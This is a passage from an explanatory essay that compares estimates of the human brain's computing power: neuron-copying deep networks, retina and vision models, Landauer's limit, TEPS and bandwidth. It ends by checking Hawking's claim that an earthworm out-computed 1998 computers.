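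Beniaguev and his colleagues first tested their method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) copied it almost perfectly. The layer 5 cell needed much larger networks. The first to succeed had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 in all, which is the source of the popular figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons per real neuron. In a wider search, the successful networks had five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four to be enough.

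After the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and raised the input rates so that the cell still fired about once a second, one layer was enough.

| Simulated neuron | Network that copied it | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | 7 layers of 128 units | 153 ms | 0.991 |

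AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a network that never predicted a spike would be right in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds.

NMDA receptors cause most of the difficulty of copying the cell, though the shape of the tree contributes too. When the team confined the synapses to smaller and smaller parts of the tree, the cell became easier to copy. Without NMDA receptors, the networks also gave almost no weight to synapses on the far end of the tree, even though the simulated cell could still produce calcium spikes there.

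The number of layers is less certain than the effect of the receptors. The team counted a copy as good when its AUC reached 0.9910, and a different cutoff would change the details. They tried only two families of network and call their result an upper bound because training may have missed a smaller network. London also cautioned in Quanta Magazine against concluding that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial unit. He thought a single layer might be enough if it had exponentially more units.

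### From one cell to 10^21 FLOP/s

Running such a network takes a lot of arithmetic, because it makes a new prediction every millisecond and each prediction uses every weight. Carlsmith, who saw an early version of this work, puts the cost of deep-network models of single neurons at 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. An integrate-and-fire neuron costs about 10^4. Multiplying the top figure by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives

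10^10 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^21 FLOP/s

If this were the brain's computing power, machines would be much further behind than most of the counts suggest. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so it would take a million of them to match one person. Shiller's figure of 2×10^15 is a peak that the chip reaches only when it can skip many multiplications by zero. All the AI computing in the world's data centres in 2024, as Sharma estimates it, would equal that of two to eleven human brains.

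The multiplication assumes that every neuron is as hard to copy as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest cells in the cortex. But most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each. Counting only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would lower the total to between 10^20 and 2×10^20. This is a modest correction, and the figure of 10^10 is a larger source of uncertainty.

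### Human and rat neurons

In 2026 the same group turned the difficulty of copying a neuron into an index. Aizenbud, Yoeli, Beniaguev and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Instead of searching for the smallest network that works, they fix the network at three layers of 128 units and measure how badly it does. The Functional Complexity Index is

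FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always 2. A neuron scores 0 if the network copies it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.5 means that the shortfall from perfect prediction is ten times as large.

They applied it to models of 24 pyramidal cells, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. Scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells and from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells. The averages were 0.22 and 0.38, so the network's shortfall was about 1.7 times as large for the human cells.

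The gap between the species is probably real, but the two groups are closer than the published values suggest. The team trained three networks for each cell from different random starting points and reported the best. For one rat cell in layer 5, the three results ranged from 0.25 to 0.31, and the worst slightly exceeds the score of the lowest human cell. Variation in training can therefore be as large as the gap between the most complex rat cell and the least complex human one.

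In an earlier draft, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the group attributed the difference mainly to the larger surface area and more complex branching of human dendrites, and to the density of their NMDA receptors and those receptors' steeper response to voltage. The same features made the rat cell hard to copy in 2021. A 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one human and one rat cell from layers 2 and 3 using networks of several depths, and the human cell is harder to copy at every depth.

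In a university press release on AlphaGalileo, Segev called a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The release suggests that such cells help to explain human intelligence. It also compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", although the only other species among the 24 models is the rat. The index does not show that a rat with human neurons would be smarter, or that the extra complexity is useful to the cells.

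This measure cannot be converted into FLOP/s either, because the network has the same depth and width for every cell and only its error rate differs. The three-layer networks also copied all 24 cells with an AUC above 0.992, which would have passed the 2021 test that seemed to require at least five layers. The comparison is imperfect because, judging by their names, the 2026 models appear to be simplified cells with passive dendrites, which lack most of the dendrites' active channels. But it shows how much the number of layers needed depends on the choice of model and test.

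The size of the networks' files gives an independent check on the FLOP/s needed per neuron. Each file takes up 59 megabytes, which at four bytes per number makes about 15 million weights. Using each weight once per millisecond takes one multiplication and one addition, or about 3×10^10 FLOP/s in all. That agrees with the top of Carlsmith's range. However, most of the weights connect the incoming spikes to the first layer, and the network multiplies them even when the input is zero. An input that carries a few spikes per second is zero in more than 99% of milliseconds. A program that skipped the zeros would produce the same output with far fewer operations, so much of the 10^10 FLOP/s comes from this type of software rather than from the neuron.

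### What a single cell can be made to do

Copying a neuron shows how complicated its behaviour is, but not what the complexity is good for. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University, investigates this with a method called TwinProp. The researchers start with a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell and an accurate deep-network copy of that model. Training methods can calculate how the copy's output changes with its inputs, so the researchers use the copy to find synapse strengths and positions that make the modelled cell perform a chosen task.

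A single neuron modelled this way can classify natural images and sounds much better than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It can also compute XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot, and 10-bit parity (whether the number of active inputs among ten is odd or even). Removing the dendrites' non-linear mechanisms or collapsing the dendritic tree makes it perform much worse.

This is better evidence for dendritic computation than the number of layers, because it identifies tasks that the simple weighted-sum model fails. It does not show that neurons in a living rat solve such tasks, since an optimiser chose the synapses using information that no neuron is known to have. It is also little help in estimating the neuron's FLOP/s. A computer can find the parity of ten bits with nine XOR operations, while a deep-network copy of the neuron that solves the problem uses billions of operations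 per second, far more than the task needs.

### The cost of imitation

Going from 10^10 FLOP/s per copy to 10^21 for the brain means treating the computation needed to imitate a device as the computation the device does. This gives far too high a figure for machines whose workings are known. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks somewhat under 2 billion times per second. If every transistor switched at every tick, and a simulation used just one operation per switch, imitating the chip would take about 1.5×10^20 operations per second. The chip's rated speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 150,000 times too high. For the older V100, which has 21 billion transistors, a clock that ticks about 1.5 billion times per second and a rated speed of some 10^14 FLOP/s, the estimate is about 300,000 times too high.

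Only some of the transistors switch at any tick, which reduces the count. But a realistic simulation would need many more than one operation per transistor, because it would have to follow currents and voltages, much as the detailed model of the rat neuron does.

The method also gives absurd results in the other direction. If a person with pencil and paper takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, matching an H100 would take about 6×10^16 people, millions of times the world's population. If the resources needed for imitation measured computing power, one chip would equal 6×10^16 brains, while the neuron copies imply that one brain equals a million chips. Both results mostly reflect how poorly suited each kind of device is to doing the other's work.

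The computation needed to imitate even a single neuron depends on the method. Beniaguev and his supervisors found that their deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it was trained to copy, partly because it used graphics chips. The neuron's own computing power was the same in both cases. By the simple count, handling the roughly 16,000 spikes that reach the simulated cell each second takes between 16,000 and 1.6 million FLOP/s, thousands of times less than the network uses.

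It is easy to tell which figure is useful for a chip, because engineers designed it to do arithmetic and everyone agrees what counts as one operation. Jonas and Kording's 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* shows how hard this would be to discover from the outside. They simulated the 6502 microprocessor, which has about 3,500 transistors, running three early video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They then disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists infer a brain area's function from the effects of damage to it. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. These belonged to general-purpose parts, such as the circuits that add numbers, but a neuroscientist might mistake them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

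The methods missed the level of description, that of registers and adders, at which the chip's work makes sense. Without that level, we cannot distinguish a transistor's contribution to the computation from the physical details of how it switches. Neuroscientists face the same problem with dendrites. Beniaguev is more hopeful. He suspects that evolution, like chip design, favours clean boundaries between components, and that the neuron, with its all-or-nothing spikes, is one of them. He would then ignore everything inside the cell except how its output depends on its input. But the computation needed to copy every transistor's input and output would also overstate how much arithmetic a chip does, so even if the neuron is a clean boundary, the computation needed to copy neurons would not measure how much the brain computes.

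Defenders of the high figure reasonably reply that nobody has shown which details of a neuron's behaviour can safely be left out. Eve Marder told Carlsmith that you need to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and for most of the brain nobody does. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the 2021 study compares one model with another, and real neurons may be more complex than the simulated cell. Shaul Druckmann, another of Carlsmith's experts, also thought it was not obvious that such detailed simulations capture everything a neuron does.

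Some evidence suggests that simpler models come close. Carlsmith lists a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues, who also tried to predict the voltage of a detailed pyramidal cell model, but with inputs like those in a living brain. Adding up the inputs and applying a single non-linear step for the whole dendritic tree was more than 90% accurate. Nobody knows whether that is accurate enough. If it is, most of what the seven-layer network learned is unnecessary. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that standard measures of accuracy don't account for what a signal means, so a model could score well overall and still miss the moment when a tiger is hiding in the bushes.

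If we don't know which details of a neuron matter, we can simulate all of them. Doing so for the whole brain would take roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, based on current simulations of the most complex neurons. A machine with much less computing power might still match the brain.

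## Estimates from the retina, from energy use and from communication

Other estimates of the brain's FLOP/s start from something easier to measure than the work of a synapse. Researchers have used a part of the brain whose job engineers can already program, the brain's energy use, and the amount of information the brain moves around. These methods avoid the question of how many operations a synapse or neuron performs, although some use the synapse count at a later step.

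### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose it because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gave it about 100 million neurons, of which only a million, the ganglion cells, send fibres to the brain through the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell signals a difference in brightness within one small patch of the image. A difference across the patch marks an edge, and a difference from one moment to the next marks motion. The calculation then runs as follows:

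1. A million ganglion cells make a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so it needs 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes 100 million MIPS.

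Moravec based his forecasts of human-level machines on this result, 10^14 instructions per second. It falls within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 obtained by counting spikes at synapses. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed spikes a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

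The fourth step is the least reliable, and Moravec's total changed when he changed it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Both times he used 10^9 for the retina. His neuron counts give only 10^12, since the brain's 100 billion neurons are 1,000 times the retina's 100 million.

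The ratio of volumes is uncertain too. If the retina's volume is 0.4 cubic centimetres, as Sarpeshkar estimated, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large, and Moravec's total falls to 4×10^12. Scaling by the number of synapses instead gives a total between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found multipliers from 1,000 to a million, so the same estimate for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

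It is hard to say which multiplier is right. Anders Sandberg objected to using volume because the two tissues are built differently, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that a brain can have smaller neurons without using more energy or material overall, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how much computing the tissue does.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also checked his total of 100 million MIPS against chess. He estimated that Deep Blue's special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that total. Kasparov played at nearly the same level as Deep Blue, so the two figures agree if a human brain works on chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. Moravec found that fraction plausible, but no independent evidence establishes it. If it were a three-hundredth,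 the same match would imply a brain of about a billion MIPS.

Moravec's other check used memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, and a brain with 100 trillion synapses that each store a byte would hold 100 million megabytes. This fits his estimate of 100 million MIPS, but he attributed the ratio in computers to customers' preference for machines that respond at a human pace. He also noted exceptions, such as audio and video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte.

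Another problem is that the 100 instructions cover only edge and motion detection. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash does not occur, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Barak Pearlmutter, one of Carlsmith's experts, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, it is still unclear how much computation the retina's other functions would add.

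### Neural networks that predict the retina's output

Recent models of the retina cover more of what it does. Stephen Baccus's laboratory at Stanford records the spikes of ganglion cells while the retina is shown natural scenes, then trains a neural network to predict them. A cell's response varies when the same scene is repeated, and the network's predictions correlate with the cell's responses about 85% to 90% as well as those responses correlate with one another.

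Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the operation counts for this network. The network's input is a patch of 50 × 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. Each unit in the first layer covers 15 × 15 pixels over all 40 steps, which takes 9,000 multiplications and as many additions. With 10,368 such units, the first layer needs 1.87×10^8 FLOP. The second layer needs about 10^7 and the last about 10^4. The network makes a new prediction 100 times a second, so predicting the response of a single ganglion cell takes 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

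A whole retina needs much less than a million times the compute for one cell, because all the cells in a patch can share the first two layers. Predicting 2,500 cells takes 2.24×10^10 FLOP/s, hardly more than predicting one. That is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. Carlsmith uses this figure but says he has no clear idea how many cells should share a network. If each network covered only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the compute would be about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell and 2×10^15 for the retina. He also considers a model by Batty and colleagues (2017), trained on primate cells, which needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. If every ganglion cell required its own copy, the retina would need 10^14 FLOP/s.

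The networks need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model the retina, 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec estimated. Multiplying by the same factors of 1,000 to a million gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Part of the gap must come from functions that Moravec left out, but much of it probably comes from the design of the networks. Carlsmith points out that an image-recognition network can run on a similar 10^10 FLOP/s while taking in about 150,000 numbers per picture, compared with 2,500 pixels per time step for Baccus's network. Such a network detects edges as a step towards recognising objects, a task the retina does not perform. Nobody has shown that predicting ganglion cell responses requires networks as large as those researchers have built, and Baccus expected a fairly small one to be enough.

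The range may also be too low. Baccus's laboratory had barely tested the model in dim light, or checked whether it reproduces correlations between neighbouring cells, and Carlsmith notes that the published version used salamanders. The cortex may be harder to model than the retina, since a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs and signals run back and forth between cortical regions. That feedback might make the exact timing of spikes matter, whereas the model averages over 10 milliseconds. Baccus said "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computation to model as retinal ones. Moravec, however, had argued that the retina is, if anything, denser than the cortex, because vision is so important that there has been strong evolutionary pressure to perfect it.

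### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith applied the same approach to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with image classifiers as the artificial counterpart. He took a network called EfficientNet-B2, which can sort pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person by one common measure. It uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the brain is then

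brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × (extra computation to reach fully human performance) ÷ (share of the brain doing the task)

Carlsmith calls both of the remaining inputs very made-up. In his middle case, he assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He also assumes that a network as robust as human vision would need 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the share of the brain used gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His most generous and most cautious assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

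There is some evidence that the networks and the cortex do related things. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained only to classify images could explain about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. But they left out almost half of the neurons they had recorded, because the picture accounted for under 15% of the variation in those cells' firing. In mice, the same area also responds to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares asking what fraction of the cortex's work a network does to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a cautious estimate such as "at least a millionth" may therefore be meaningless.

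The estimate also depends on the task chosen. A network that finds and outlines several objects in a picture used about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Eric Drexler got lower figures, 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s, by comparing speech recognition and translation programs with the share of the brain he thought such tasks took up. AI Impacts (2015), a group that researches the future of AI, summarises his conclusion as a basic capacity below 10^15. Kurzweil reached 10^14 from a program that locates sounds.

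Image classifiers are still useful as a test of the highest estimates. Copying one cortical neuron with a deep network takes up to 10^10 FLOP/s, as much as EfficientNet-B2 uses to classify ten pictures a second. If the brain computed 10^21 FLOP/s, and human-level recognition took 10^12 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's middle case, a hundred neurons should be enough for it. Under his most cautious assumption about the network, the number rises only to a thousand. The brain devotes hundreds of millions of neurons to early vision alone, so either it uses them very wastefully or the copies overstate what each one contributes.

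### Landauer's limit

Physics offers a way to bound the brain's computation from above. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Suppose that a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, has fallen. By the second law of thermodynamics the total cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat per erased bit is

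E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so

E = 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit

The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, and dividing one figure by the other gives

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bit erasures per second

The true figure may be about a third of this, since some estimates put the brain's power consumption at 10 watts and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to keeping cells alive rather than to signalling.

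To convert bits into FLOP/s, Carlsmith considers a conventional computer running on the same power. When it combines two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit result, it erases at least 8 bits, so it could do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Existing digital multiplier designs also erase around 500 bits at intermediate steps of each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19.

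These limits apply to a conventional computer with the brain's power supply. They do not strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because a brain may not compute by erasing bits. For example, a device that splits a number into its two prime factors destroys no information, because multiplying the factors recovers the number. Landauer's principle therefore sets no minimum energy for the device, even though an ordinary computer would need a huge number of FLOP to factor a large number. In theory, any computation can run almost entirely on reversible steps, which keep enough information to be undone, with a modest amount of extra time and memory.

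Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) gives a more brain-like example, in which proteins carry out the multiplications of an artificial neural network directly, without erasing anything. The multiplications would have to be reversible, but this would not make them less useful in such networks. Christiano concluded that the principle by itself does not rule out a brain of this kind.

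He was nevertheless confident that no such thing happens, because of the brain's hardware. Reversible machinery has to be extremely precise, because it cannot spend energy to force its parts back into a known state. The brain is warm, noisy and made of large components, and it dissipates far more energy than the minimum. A typical spike in the cortex releases about 10^10 times kT or more, and the physicist David Wolpert described the spike to Carlsmith as very complicated machinery for passing on a single bit. ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the brain's energy, releases about 25 kT when it breaks down, and the brain can use at most about 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was willing to bet that it takes at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the brain at or below 10^19 FLOP/s.

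Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, disagreed in part. He thought it possible that some processes in the brain are nearly reversible and play a role in computation. Carlsmith sides with the majority of his experts and thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. He admits that the most persuasive arguments concern the wastefulness of neurons and barely use Landauer's principle.

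The brain's energy budget is another reason not to treat the computing power needed to simulate the brain as the brain's own. By Carlsmith's very rough estimate, running the detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron for every neuron in the brain might take 10^24 FLOP/s. Even if each operation erased only one bit, a computer would need at least about 3,000 watts, while the brain uses 20.

### Traversed edges per second

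In large machines, moving data often takes more time and energy than arithmetic, but FLOP/s figures leave it out. The brain also devotes much of its volume and at least a tenth of its energy to the fibres that carry spikes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers on communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer builds a large random network of points and links, picks a starting point, and visits all of that point's neighbours, then all of theirs, and so on until it has reached every point it can. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

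A brain cannot take the test, but it is a network in which signals travel along links. AI Impacts therefore treats each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

The best computer on the list in November 2014, Sequoia at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, scored 2.3×10^13, just above the bottom of the range. Points in the test network have 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand, and the test ignores communication inside a cell. AI Impacts thinks these differences matter little, mainly because the time to follow links depends mostly on the total number of links.

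To convert links per second to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, which followed about 1.9 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or one link for every 500 or so FLOP. If brains had the same ratio, they would do 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

This route still depends on the synapse count. The conversion in effect allows about 500 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 for the signal itself. The 500 reflects the balance between arithmetic and communication that supercomputer designers thought worth building, and Christiano notes that this balance has changed over time. Traditional processors did less arithmetic for each unit of communication than the graphics chips now used for AI, so applying the older ratio to the brain would give a very low figure. Precision also complicates the comparison. As R&D World explains,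 the main supercomputer ranking counts 64-bit operations, while AI chips gain speed by using shorter numbers, and synapses seem to need only about 8 bits.

### A brain against a single graphics chip

Christiano made his own comparison of communication, using the information in each spike. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can fall in any of 1,000 slots, so it carries about 10 bits. Microsecond precision would only double this figure. From the total length of the brain's fibres, he estimated that the brain moves at most about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 over short ones.

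A V100 graphics chip moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3×10^11 to other chips, so it exceeds the brain's rates by factors of 10 and 300. Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable in one respect, the middle guess should be that they are also comparable in the respects you know nothing about. The V100 does 10^14 FLOP/s, so by this argument the brain would do that or less.

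The weakness of this method is that other facts about the brain give very different answers. The V100 uses 300 watts, fifteen times as much as the brain, so the same reasoning from power would put the brain at about 7×10^12 FLOP/s. Reasoning from memory would put it at 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s, because storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

Christiano has a better argument, which is that evolution and chip designers both have to divide limited energy and space between computing and moving information, and more of one is worth less without more of the other. If the brain did 10^20 FLOP/s with as little bandwidth as it has, it would have gained by giving up some computation for more fibres. Getting a number from this argument requires knowing how much each resource adds to performance, and Christiano offered only a rough starting point.

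### All the routes together

| Route | FLOP/s for the whole brain | What the figure depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Operations needed for each spike that arrives |
| Copying every neuron with a deep network | 10^21 | Whether the cost of imitation measures computation |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up in several ways | 10^12 to 10^15 | Whether edges and motion are most of the retina's work |
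| Networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | Whether the networks need to be as large as they are |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | The share of the cortex that recognises images |
| Speech, translation and sound location | 10^12 to 10^14 | The share of the brain given to each task |
| Landauer's limit | At most 10^19 to 7×10^21 | Whether each useful operation erases at least one bit |
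| ATP supply | At most 10^20 | Whether a FLOP's worth of work takes at least one ATP |
| TEPS | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | Whether brains balance computing and communication as supercomputers do |
| Bandwidth of a V100 | 10^14 or less | Whether equal bandwidth implies equal computing |

No figure lies inside every range, even excluding the neuron copies. The ranges from Moravec's retina and the V100 comparison stop at or below 10^15, while those from the retina networks and TEPS begin at 10^16. Most of the ranges overlap with 10^13 to 10^17, but overlap is likely with a range that covers four orders of magnitude.

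Some of the agreement also comes from shared inputs. The synapse count and the TEPS figure are both calculated by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, so if neurons fired ten times as often as people think, both would rise tenfold and still agree. Christiano's bandwidth estimate would also rise, by six or seven times. Estimates that scale up from a known task all require someone to choose a multiplier, and that person usually knows what totals others have reached.

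The estimates from the retina and from image classifiers provide the most independent support, because their starting figures come from the computation that vision programs use, not from synapses or firing rates. Together with the brain's energy budget, they make it hard to believe that a machine would need vastly more than 10^17 FLOP/s to match a brain. They are much less useful for determining how far below that the answer lies. An H100 chip, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s, equals at least ten brains by Christiano's comparison, but only between a tenth and a three-hundredth of one by AI Impacts' conversion.

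## Testing the earthworm comparison

Checking whether a 1998 computer had less computing power than an earthworm's brain is easier than measuring a human brain, because a worm has so few neurons. The answer depends on the worm's neuron count, the computing power equivalent to one neuron, and the computer's speed. The neuron count and the computer's speed are uncertain by less than a factor of ten, but estimates of the computing power per neuron differ by a factor of a hundred million, so the answer depends mostly on which estimate is used.

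### Neurons in the worm, instructions in the computer

An earthworm's nerve cord runs along its underside and has a small cluster of nerve cells, called a ganglion, in almost every segment. Its brain is a larger ganglion of two joined lobes above the throat. *The Number of Ganglion-Cells in the Intact and Regenerated Nervous-System* (Banvolgyi, 1994) reports more nerve cells in the brain of the common earthworm, *Lumbricus terrestris*, than in the ganglia of its segments. The ganglion just below the throat had about as many as an ordinary segment's ganglion.

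The leech, another segmented worm, can be used to estimate the earthworm's total neuron count because neuroscientists have studied its ganglia almost cell by cell. *Serotonin induces or inhibits neuritic regeneration of leech CNS neurons* (Vargas, Alfaro-Rodríguez and Perez-Orive, 2019) describes a Mexican species with 21 ganglia along its body, four fused in the head and seven fused in the tail. Each holds about 400 neurons. Animal Ethics' *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates* counts only the 21 body ganglia and gets 8,400 neurons. Counting all 32 gives 12,800, so 10,000 is a reasonable round figure.

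The figure of 10,000 neurons for an earthworm could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction. *Lumbricus terrestris* has around 150 segments, and if each had a ganglion with as many neurons as a leech's, the total would be 60,000. But Hawking spoke of the worm's brain, and a leech's four head ganglia hold only about 1,600.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. A good desktop in early 1998 had an Intel Pentium II processor with 7.5 million transistors. The fastest Pentium II on sale when Hawking spoke ran at 333 MHz and could complete at most one floating point operation per cycle, or about 3×10^8 FLOP/s. The best experimental supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, could do a few million MIPS.

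### Four answers to one sum

At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, 10,000 neurons are equivalent to 10 million instructions per second (MIPS). Personal computers reached that speed in 1993, and by the time of the lecture they were more than ten times faster. A worm with 60,000 neurons would be equivalent to 60 MIPS, which is still slower than those computers.

Counting spikes at synapses gives a less definite answer. Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, works out to between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, so matching the worm would take between 10^6 and 10^10 FLOP/s. The desktop's 3×10^8 falls inside that range, 300 times above the low end and about 30 times below the high end. The 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith judged probably enough for a human brain scales down to 10^8 for the worm, a third of the desktop's speed.

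This calculation probably overstates the earthworm's computing power, because it assumes that each earthworm neuron has as many synapses as a human one. The much smaller roundworm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses among 302 neurons, or 25 each. If earthworm neurons also had only 25, simulating the synapses would take at most 2.5×10^7 FLOP/s, which the desktop could easily manage. The high end would then come entirely from working out when each neuron fires, using the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take over a million FLOP/s per neuron. However, honeybees have about 1,000 synapses per neuron, so the *C. elegans* figure may be too low for an earthworm.

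Hawking's claim is strongest when a neuron's computing power is estimated from the deep networks that researchers train to copy single neurons. These networks need up to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^14 FLOP/s for the worm. The desktop would be 300,000 times too slow, and even the best supercomputers would be tens of times too slow. But this estimate assumes that a neuron does as much computing as it takes to imitate it, and that an earthworm's neurons are as hard to copy as a large cell in a rat's cortex.

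| Yardstick | Worm with 10,000 neurons | Desktop of 1998 | Best supercomputers of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's rate per neuron | 10^7 instructions per second | Over 10 times ahead | Hundreds of thousands of times ahead |
| Counting spikes, low end | 10^6 FLOP/s | 300 times ahead | Millions of times ahead |
| Counting spikes, high end | 10^10 FLOP/s | 30 times behind | Hundreds of times ahead |
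| Deep-network copies | 10^14 FLOP/s | 300,000 times behind | Tens of times behind |

If "computers" includes supercomputers, only the last of the four measures supports Hawking, and it is the least credible. The caption in his 2001 book, which put the worm ahead "in computational power", was therefore probably wrong. The claim was more defensible for desktop computers, which could have been behind the worm if reproducing a neuron's work requires something like the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

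### Moravec's insects

Moravec's comparisons of computers and animals from the same years disagree with Hawking's. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that the personal computers of 1999 matched insect nervous systems but fell short of a goldfish's brain, which weighs a tenth of a gram. According to Animal Ethics, most insects have between 100,000 and a million neurons. That is 10 to 100 times as many as the worm in the calculation above, so a computer that matched an insect would be well ahead of an earthworm.

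Moravec rated insects inconsistently. In 1998 he called 1 MIPS "insect brainpower", and in 2000 he called robots with 10 MIPS "barely insectlike". His rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron would give insects 100 to 1,000 MIPS. These ratings differ by a factor of up to a thousand, but the earthworm falls below a 1998 desktop on all of them, since it has far fewer neurons than most insects. The goldfish would have been a safer choice for Hawking. At the 50,000 MIPS per gram that Moravec used for a rat's brain, a goldfish's brain would rate 5,000 MIPS, which no 1990s desktop could reach.

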